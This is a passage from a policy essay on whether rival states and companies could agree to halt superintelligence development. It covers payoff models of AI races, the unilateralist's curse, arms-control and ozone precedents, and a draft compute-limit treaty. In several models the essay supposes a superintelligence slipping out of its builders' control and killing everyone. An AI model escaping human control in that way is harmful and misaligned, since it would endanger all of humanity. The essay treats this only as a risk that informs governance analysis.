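Leaders who put the risk of extinction at 50% would hold back from building superintelligence even if they saw only a small chance that their rivals would do the same, but those who put it at 5% would want something close to proof, which only good verification could provide.

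Changing one payoff at a time moves the 4% line a long way:

| Change | Risk at which holding becomes the best reply to holding |
|---|---|
| Extinction counts as −9,900 | 0.4% |
| Extinction counts as −300 | 10% |
| Mutual holding is worth 90 | 1% |
| Mutual holding is worth 20 | 8% |
| Winning is worth 200 | 13% |
| Winning is worth 900 | 47% |

The last two rows correspond to Aschenbrenner's objection that whatever convinces leaders of the danger will also convince them of the power they could gain. If a briefing raised a president's estimate of the risk from 2% to 10% but also doubled the value he placed on winning, he would still want to race even if his rival held back.

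The value of losing, L, does not appear in the formula. This matters for an argument that the commentator Hunter Ash made in 2026. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and criticises it. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and so deter an attack, but a country that refrains from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeds. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

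The post replies that fear of losing gives nobody a reason to break an agreement that the other side is keeping. In its version of the game, each side gets zero if both keep the agreement. Breaking it stops being worthwhile at a 50% risk of extinction only if extinction is exactly as bad as winning is good. That threshold is 10% if extinction is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

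Ash's worry still matters, because a side that dreads losing needs more assurance. In the worked example, if losing were worth −100 instead of 20, the confidence needed at a 10% risk would rise from 37.5% to 60%.

### Does a second racer make things more dangerous?

So far the risk has been the same whether one side races or both do. Suppose instead that the risk is 10% with one racer and higher with two. If the risk with two racers is above 13.75%, a side whose rival is racing does worse by joining than by holding, which gives it −72. Holding is then the best choice whatever the other side does, so neither side needs assurance that the other will hold.

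A second racer could plausibly add that much risk. If each project had its own independent 10% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk would be 19%. Two sides in a close race might also cut corners that a lone developer would not. But the second project may never matter if the first superintelligence determines what happens afterward, and two projects may be hardly more dangerous than one if both use the same flawed methods.

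*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares these possibilities in a simpler game. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. A side that starts the process gains 1, but both sides then suffer an expected damage of r. When r is 1/4, both sides are better off if both start. When r is 3/4 and the damage from two projects adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2 and the damage adds up, each side does better by not starting, whatever the other does. But if r is 3/2 and a second project adds no damage, the game is an assurance game.

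Conitzer illustrates this last case with a story about two neighbours in a duplex that may be so flammable that one lit candle would burn down both halves. A neighbour who is sure that the other will light candles may as well enjoy some too, since abstaining would not save the house. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation, and suggests habit as the reason. Perhaps both neighbours have always lit tiny, harmless candles, and then one day the shop has only huge ones. AI developers may likewise expect each other to push ahead because doing so used to be fairly safe.

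*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding that a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter rivals and even widens the range of conditions in which they deploy AGI at an expected loss. It attributes this to a "cancellation effect". In the worked example, when p equals q, a side facing a racer gains 40(1 − q) by racing too. The value of extinction does not affect this gain because the side runs the same risk of extinction whether or not it races.

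This explains well why sides that believe in the danger can stay trapped in a race. In the worked example, however, the risk of extinction cancels out only if the rival will race anyway. If the rival would hold back, a side that races creates the risk itself, so the full harm of extinction counts against racing.

### Other models of two rivals

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used a similar argument to question whether AI was an arms race. In her game, building lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from its rival. If building is safe, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If building always destroys everything, neither side has a reason to build, even if the other does.

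Grace then sets the chance of destruction at 50%. Building alone now loses 1 on average, while both holding loses nothing. If the rival builds, building loses 6 and holding loses 10, so each side wants to do whatever the other does. In this game, a country loses 10 whether it is destroyed or conquered. So even a country that thought defeat was as bad as extinction could be in an assurance game, and with Grace's numbers it would be in one at any risk of destruction between 45% and 90%.

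Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and safety research partly helps the rival. In one of her examples, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. The other side's best response is still to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a better chance of winning. Grace calls her models flawed and concludes only that it is far from obvious whether a country should race. But her example shows that a country expecting its rival to race has an option besides racing or giving up.

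*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the think tank RAND, finds a similar dividing line. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one country will build AGI, and if either accelerates, both bear an extra loss from the greater danger. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and that being first is worth 100 more than being second. Accelerating is then worth 20 before subtracting the shared loss. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that loss is below 20 and an assurance game if it is above 20. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

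Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead. They assume that a country which wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a country that wins after pausing has none. Depending on how bad it is to lose control, and on how far ahead the leader is, they find four possible situations:

- In "Preemption", both race.
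- In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses, but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

According to the paper's formulas, two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, will both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. A smaller prize for the winner or more uncertainty about the technology lowers these thresholds.

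These results are encouraging for advocates of a halt, but neither the RAND model nor the one by Roussel and colleagues really includes a halt. Even when both countries choose the cautious option, one of them still builds the technology. The models are therefore better evidence about whether rivals would build superintelligence carefully than about whether they would choose not to build it.

### When everyone is determined to build

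The same limitation applies to the best-known model of an AI race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) ask how much safety competing teams would sacrifice. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster.

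Two other quantities matter. One is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other is μ, the range over which the teams' skills vary. When it is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. If n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the risk of disaster is

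1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. Reducing hostility or merging projects could therefore lower the risk a lot, even if no team stops.

Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn their own skill levels, or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, but without any information about skill levels, it can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

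This need not count against the transparency that a treaty would need, because inspectors would check whether a rival is building at all, which Armstrong and colleagues do not model. Teams in their model have no option to refrain from building, and at full enmity a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. The model shows how competition can reduce safety among teams that have decided to build, but not that they had to build.

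### The most optimistic actor decides

Two countries might agree about the danger, but twenty companies are less likely to. If any one of them can build superintelligence alone, the most optimistic company decides whether it gets built. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, show that this problem arises even if everyone wants only what is best for the world.

Suppose that a project is harmful, and each actor has a probability m of mistakenly judging it beneficial. If N actors judge independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

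1 − (1 − m)^N.

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of going ahead in error, the probability that at least one does is 23% with five actors and 64% with twenty.

AI companies do not judge the danger independently, since their staff read the same research and move between firms. This makes the curse weaker than the formula implies. But people who think AI is too dangerous to build rarely start AI companies, so those in a position to build it may be more optimistic than the average expert.

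Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. They could also require a wider margin of confidence, because if everyone else has considered the project and declined, their own estimate is probably too high. In one version of the model with four actors, each should go ahead only if the project looks good by at least one standard deviation.

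*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even those who proposed a rule against acting alone concede that history does not clearly support it. Such a rule also restrains dissenters who are right. That is a serious objection to applying the rule everywhere, but a weaker one when a mistake could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

The curse also works in reverse, because the least worried government can block a treaty that every signatory must ratify. A halt is therefore much easier to arrange if a few powerful states can begin it without unanimous consent and few actors can build superintelligence.

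### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers the effects of competition over much longer periods. An "evolutionary future" is one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming.

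Assadi thinks that at least one of three conditions would be needed to prevent such a future:

1. a world government that can ban practices which bring a competitive advantage;
2. strong coordination between independent states; or
3. a defensive advantage so strong that a community can ignore its competitors and survive.

Someone might think there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 75% chance of no strong defence given both. Multiplying these, they should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 42% or more, provided humanity survives long enough to have one.

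Assadi sets aside extinction from superintelligence, which is a different problem. Stone Age farmers and foragers could not make a worldwide agreement or foresee where farming would lead, whereas today's leaders can talk to each other and have heard the warnings. Farming also gave the groups that adopted it more land, though not better health. A lethal superintelligence would give its builders no such lasting advantage. The comparison with farming fits better while AI is still profitable and the danger uncertain, because a company or country that holds back then may lose influence to those that don't.

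Assadi also explains why rational rivals can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war. They may have different information about their relative strength and be unable to share it safely. Or they may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. If a country accepts a poor deal because its rival is stronger, the deal strengthens the rival further, and the country has no guarantee that the rival won't demand more later.

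Under Aschenbrenner's plan to secure a lead first and bargain with China afterwards, China could do little to hold the American-led alliance to its promises once the alliance had superintelligence. A mutual halt requires less trust, since neither side gives the other a decisive advantage by keeping to it.

Assadi discusses having each party to a treaty deposit a large sum that it loses if it cheats. That might work for an environmental treaty, but it would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant, unless the government also feared the result.

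### Leaders who disagree, and leaders who want something else

In the worked example, both sides agree about the risk. If they disagree, one unconvinced government is enough to start a race. Suppose one country's leaders put the risk at 10% and the other's at 2%. The less worried country expects a payoff of 80 if it races while the other holds, and 60 if both hold, so it races. The more worried country foresees this and races too, because it then expects −36 from racing and −72 from holding.

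The worried country could also change its rival's incentives. The rival would gain only 20 by breaking an agreement, so sanctions or trade concessions worth more than 20 would remove the temptation. The worried country estimates that moving from a mutual race to mutual holding is worth 96 to it, so it could make such concessions and still come out ahead. The difficulty is finding penalties and rewards that both sides find credible.

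A leader's own interests may also differ from the country's. Superintelligence might cure ageing, and one commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* pointed out that building it soon could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives almost forever. Imagine an elderly leader who values mutual holding at only 20 and, because he cares mainly about his own death, counts extinction as −200. If his rival held, he would race unless the risk of extinction were at least 27%. The post's author replied that heads of AI companies might think this way but that most government leaders do not yet take life extension into account.

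Elections have a similar effect, even without the hope of immortality. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party in the United States is also competing for the next presidential term, which can favour policies that bring benefits before the danger arrives.

### Repeated choices

Treating the race as one decision is a simplification, because countries can change course from month to month. Repeated decisions often make cooperation easier, since each side can threaten to race later if the other races now. That threat is weaker with superintelligence because the side making it may never get the chance to carry it out.

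Abraham and colleagues model this by giving AGI some chance of arriving in each round, after which the game ends. While that chance is low, two countries can sustain a slower pace if it benefits them more in the meantime than both accelerating would. As AGI gets closer, the prize for being first matters more and future punishment matters less. So an agreement may be easier to sustain if states make it well before anyone is close to superintelligence, but leaders may not be frightened enough to make one until later.

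### Knowing what the other side believes

Two sides that both believe in the danger can also fail to hold back because each is wrong about what the other believes. Suppose the American and Chinese leaders both privately put the risk at 10%, but each thinks the other puts it at 1%. Each then expects the other to race, so both race, without knowing that a halt would suit them both.

Two governments that each privately believe superintelligence is dangerous still lack common knowledge of the danger. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Briefing each government confidentially would not create common knowledge, but briefing both leaders in the same room might, because each would see the other listening.

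Grace thinks people overlook how much coordination happens without treaties. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everyone knows it is a bad idea. If building superintelligence were as plainly bad for the builder, spreading good information might produce most of the restraint needed. People also avoid things that those around them condemn, and countries sometimes adopt similar rules without a central agreement. These habits would be most useful if nearly everyone came to see superintelligence as lethal. If fear were more moderate, a country would still want to know that others were also holding back, and widespread disapproval would not reveal a secret project.

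Public statements can help leaders learn what their rivals believe, but they are weak evidence. In the worked example, a side does better if its rival holds, whatever it plans to do itself, so a government that intends to race has a reason to say that it is frightened and wants a halt. Closing a valuable AI project or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be more convincing, because a government planning to race would want to keep the project running and the inspectors out.

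## What past restraint of dangerous technologies shows

Almost every country has renounced chemical and biological weapons, and most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons never did. People who call coordination impossible often appeal to history as well as game theory, saying that states never give up a powerful technology, but these cases show that this is wrong as a general rule. It is less clear whether any of them resembles superintelligence closely enough to be encouraging.

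### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. That December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

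The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a halt to superintelligence, since it would have kept a potentially decisive weapon from every great power at once. It failed partly because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. States that agreed on a halt before anyone had superintelligence would avoid that problem, although the leading country would still have to give up its lead.

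Later efforts aimed mainly to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counts nine today. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

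Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors check that they do not divert material from power stations and laboratories. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

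The treaty is now under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that members failed to agree on a joint statement for the third review conference in a row. Military enforcement has also damaged verification. According to SIPRI, the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 led to the end of continuous monitoring there.

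States first banned the kinds of nuclear tests they could most easily check for. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on how many inspections a full ban would need. In 1974 the two superpowers banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, a limit that the Congressional Research Service (2025) lists among America's current obligations. A 1996 treaty would ban all tests, but it has still not entered into force (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

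States have mostly observed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* counts more than 2,000 tests since 1945, but only North Korea has tested since 1998, most recently in 2017. An earlier pause lasted only from 1958 to 1961.

The present moratorium on nuclear tests may not last either. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, President Trump suggested in October 2025 that he would order American tests to resume. American officials have also accused Russia and China of testing in secret. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* replies that monitoring data on a suspected Chinese test in 2020 are inconclusive. An agreement can be hard to sustain if small violations are hard to detect.

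The United States and Russia also cut their own arsenals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and now has 12,187. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits this decline to a series of agreements between the two countries. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each send inspectors to the other's bases. Those visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

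New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied and that Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Russia says it will respect the limits as long as the United States does. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

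China has never accepted such a cap. The American estimate of China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. China argues that its arsenal is still far smaller than America's or Russia's. In November 2026 the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "must never be fought". They announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

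For half a century, then, two hostile superpowers limited their most important weapons, which is good evidence that rivals can restrain themselves without trusting each other. But the warheads they gave up were not needed to deter an attack, and neither side came close to giving up its last few hundred. That fits Aschenbrenner's argument that partial disarmament can be stable even if total disarmament would not be.

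### Biological and chemical weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon, and 190 countries have joined it, but it has no inspectors. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, and he gave up little by doing so because the United States had nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

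The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for an AI treaty. The Soviet Union hid a huge violation for about fifteen years, and even a leak that killed dozens of people did not expose it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the Soviet programme existed partly because the Soviet Union had no assurance that the Americans were complying. Inspections could have provided that assurance as well as exposing the Soviet violation, but countries have still not agreed to any inspections. According to SIPRI, talks on strengthening the convention were in procedural deadlock at the end of 2025.

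Restraint of chemical weapons has a better record. After gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use, though not its possession. Germany, Britain and the United States had large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against one another on the battlefield, partly because they feared retaliation. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned possession too. It has 193 parties, and its inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023.

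Syria violated the Chemical Weapons Convention after joining it in 2013. It declared a programme that inspectors thought they had eliminated by 2016, but investigators later proved that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. SIPRI writes that other members tried for a decade to bring Syria into compliance and failed, until a new government promised in 2025 to cooperate.

SIPRI still calls the Chemical Weapons Convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties. It survived Syria's violations because they threatened Syrians far more than they threatened other members. No great power had to worry that Syria would use its gas to dominate the world. A treaty on superintelligence could not tolerate even one successful violation, because it might end the treaty and kill everyone.

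### Ozone and climate

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

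The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Rich countries cut ozone-depleting chemicals first and paid poorer ones to follow, and members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Producers could also sell substitutes. DuPont, an American company and the largest maker of CFCs, opposed early limits but came to support international ones as it developed replacements.

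Some producers cheated here too, and other countries caught them. Air samples showed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen after 2012. Researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Unlike a germ laboratory, a CFC factory releases gas that instruments can detect from thousands of kilometres away.

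Climate policy has gone much worse. Countries adopted a convention on climate change in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States has left that agreement twice. Climate policy has still partly succeeded, because governments subsidised solar panels, wind turbines and batteries until they became cheap, and forecasts of warming are lower than they were before Paris.

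Ozone depletion and climate change both have worldwide causes and do worldwide harm. But a handful of firms made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, while almost every household and industry burned fossil fuels. Today's AI is becoming more like fossil fuels as businesses come to depend on it. No business depends on superintelligence yet, so halting its development while leaving existing systems running would disrupt much less than banning coal.

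### Restraint among biologists

In July 1974 a group of prominent American molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment. The American government adopted similar guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

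Researchers seem to have kept to the pause even though no one had yet been harmed. But the pause covered only some experiments and lasted less than a year, and the researchers belonged to a small profession that depended on public grants. AI researchers at a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would find it harder to do the same.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway, to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment seems to have discouraged imitators, but it came too late to stop him. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, and the world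 could tolerate it only because his experiment endangered a few children rather than everyone.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. The group has investigated three of them in detail:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated cost of holding back |
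|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid-19 pandemic |

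In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from these studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Social norms accounted for much of the restraint. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics might have lost its standing and gone out of business. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and two years later the number of geoengineering papers had risen more than twentyfold. A small profession can therefore hold a technology back for decades, but one respected dissenter can undo much of that restraint.

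Limits on use also slowed development. Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. After about 1970, public opposition and regulation reduced the number of new nuclear power plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Regulators had little reason to relax the rules, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something that would have gone well.

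Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies. Society would have gained a great deal from faster vaccine trials, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have. He expects the value of AI to be easier for its makers to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, but he isn't sure how AI compares with new drugs. Italy could also ban nuclear power without worrying that France would use its reactors to conquer it, whereas a country that gives up superintelligence would worry that a rival would use it for conquest. These cases are therefore better evidence that societies will give up large benefits for safety than that they will do so when a rival could take advantage.

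### Skill or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This might mean that humanity is good at handling dangerous technology, or only that it has been lucky. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris presents the dispute as a conversation between himself and the more optimistic people he argues with. He says the optimists tend to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, while people on his side tend to put it at about 40–80%.

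His side points to the near misses and to reckless projects such as the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. According to an essay in the Claremont Review of Books, the world came closest to nuclear war in October 1962 and the autumn of 1983. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

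The optimists distrust such stories because dramatic ones spread whether or not the danger was real. They prefer questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons countries would use in war over the next fifty years. Shlegeris concedes that he would have lost that bet, but he thinks he would have won many others, including one on whether somebody would build a doomsday machine.

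The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against a very high annual risk, but it fits easily with a risk that would make war more likely than not over the next 80 years. If the chance of nuclear war were 5% a year, the world would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 80 years without one. At 2% a year that chance would be 20%, and at 1% a year it would be 45%.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he mostly agreed with the optimists. He suspects that some "filter" makes really bad failures unlikely, even though nobody has identified it. If covid-19 turned out to be a biosecurity failure, he would conclude that the filter was much weaker than he had thought. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will happen with AI unless we know what the filter is. If leaders have avoided nuclear war because they feared retaliation,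 for instance, that is little evidence that we will avoid an accident with a new technology.

Other readers objected that the evidence is biased, because nobody survives to discuss a disaster that kills everyone. Lukas Finnveden illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent with dangerous technology. If it is competent, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that only one person in twenty does, and a 10% chance that nobody does. If it is incompetent, those chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. Ordinary reasoning from the fact that everyone survived raises the probability of competence from 50% to 87.5%. A rival approach, based only on how typical that experience is among survivors, raises it to just 52%.

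The objection matters much less if a nuclear war would have left most people alive. Suppose the worst outcome kills a tenth of humanity, with a 10% chance of happening if humans are competent and a 70% chance if they are not. If we start from even odds and then see no such disaster, ordinary reasoning gives a 75% probability that humans are competent, and the rival approach gives 74%. Shah made the same point without the numbers. No man-made disaster has killed a tenth of humanity, though the Second World War killed about 2%. Survivorship can't explain why there have been none that large, because most people would have survived one.

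Even on the optimists' reading, the nuclear record mainly shows that leaders held back from using the weapons. Starting a nuclear war required a decision by leaders who knew it would be a disaster. They were far less restrained in building the weapons. Building superintelligence may itself be the fatal step, and the people who take it may believe they have made it safe.

### How superintelligence compares

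The features that seem to have helped or hindered restraint are mixed in the case of superintelligence:

| Feature | Where it helped | Where it hindered | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A handful of firms made most CFCs | Every economy burns fossil fuels | Favourable for now: a few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Visibility | Seismic stations detect nuclear tests | Biopreparat looked like civilian science | Mixed: data centres are easy to see, but their purpose is not |
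| Value | Gas added little to nuclear arsenals | The bomb seemed decisive in 1946 | Very unfavourable |
| Substitutes | DuPont could sell other refrigerants | Clean energy was expensive for decades | Mixed: narrower AI could bring many of the benefits, but not the same power over rivals |
| Belief in the harm | Scientists measured the ozone hole | Climate damage builds slowly | Weak: expert estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty |
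| Earlier disaster | Gas had killed soldiers in the First World War | Soviet officials covered up the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk | None on a large scale |

The number of actors may grow as training becomes cheaper, which would make coordination harder. How visible development is depends on what inspectors could learn about chips and data centres, which the next section covers.

People have restrained dangerous technologies without first suffering a disaster. Biologists paused recombinant DNA research without one, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the ozone hole had caused widespread harm. Disasters help, though, and Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima years later. But people don't always learn the lesson that experts would draw. Chernobyl was an argument for better reactor design, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear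 power. An AI accident that killed thousands of people might lead to a halt, or it might lead each government to build its own AI as a defence.

The analogy between superintelligence and past technologies is weakest in how much a state could gain. In the successful cases, states gave up something they could replace, or something that would not have let them dominate their rivals. The closest exception is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles. A perfect defence would have let one side attack without fear of retaliation. The treaty lasted thirty years, but neither side knew how to build a perfect defence, and the United States withdrew once it wanted to build a limited one. Great powers have never jointly given up a technology that their leaders thought would decide the contest between them.

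The analogy with nuclear weapons can also make a halt look harder than it is. A nuclear bomb does not destroy the country that builds it, and having one may well make that country safer. If leaders thought superintelligence would kill its own makers, they would have a reason to hold back that no nuclear power ever had. There is little historical evidence of how strongly leaders would act on that reason, because they have never faced a weapon they expected to destroy its owner as soon as it worked.

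A halt would also have less room for failure. Having nine nuclear powers instead of 25 is a success because the danger from nuclear weapons depends partly on how many countries have them. Korzekwa makes the same point about nuclear power. Someone who worries about waste will think two plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be good enough.

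Finally, a halt is easier in one way because superintelligence does not exist yet, so no army depends on it and nobody has to hand it over. States have banned weapons that nobody had yet deployed. A 1967 treaty prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1995 agreement prohibits lasers designed to blind soldiers. Governments did not think they were giving up much in either case.

A halt to AI development would also be harder to define. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI improves in many small steps, most of them useful, and nobody knows which one would be fatal. A treaty would have to limit something measurable, such as the size of a training run, at a level well short of superintelligence. To be confident of stopping dangerous AI, governments would then have to give up some AI that was harmless and profitable.

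## Whether an agreement could be verified and enforced

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that is the most detailed attempt to set measurable limits on AI by international agreement. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. A technical body would do the daily work, and an Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, could veto its decisions.

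### What the draft bans and allows

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban starts below the amount of compute companies were already using. The authors would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the compute limit low because a limit that is too high could be fatal.

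Under the rules on hardware, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, may operate only at a site that its government has declared and inspectors monitor. Owners keep their chips and can go on running existing models, so a service like ChatGPT could continue. Governments have 120 days to find and register the chips already in their countries, and inspectors track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

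The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that would help people evade inspection. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow applications remain legal.

### How far sixteen chips can get

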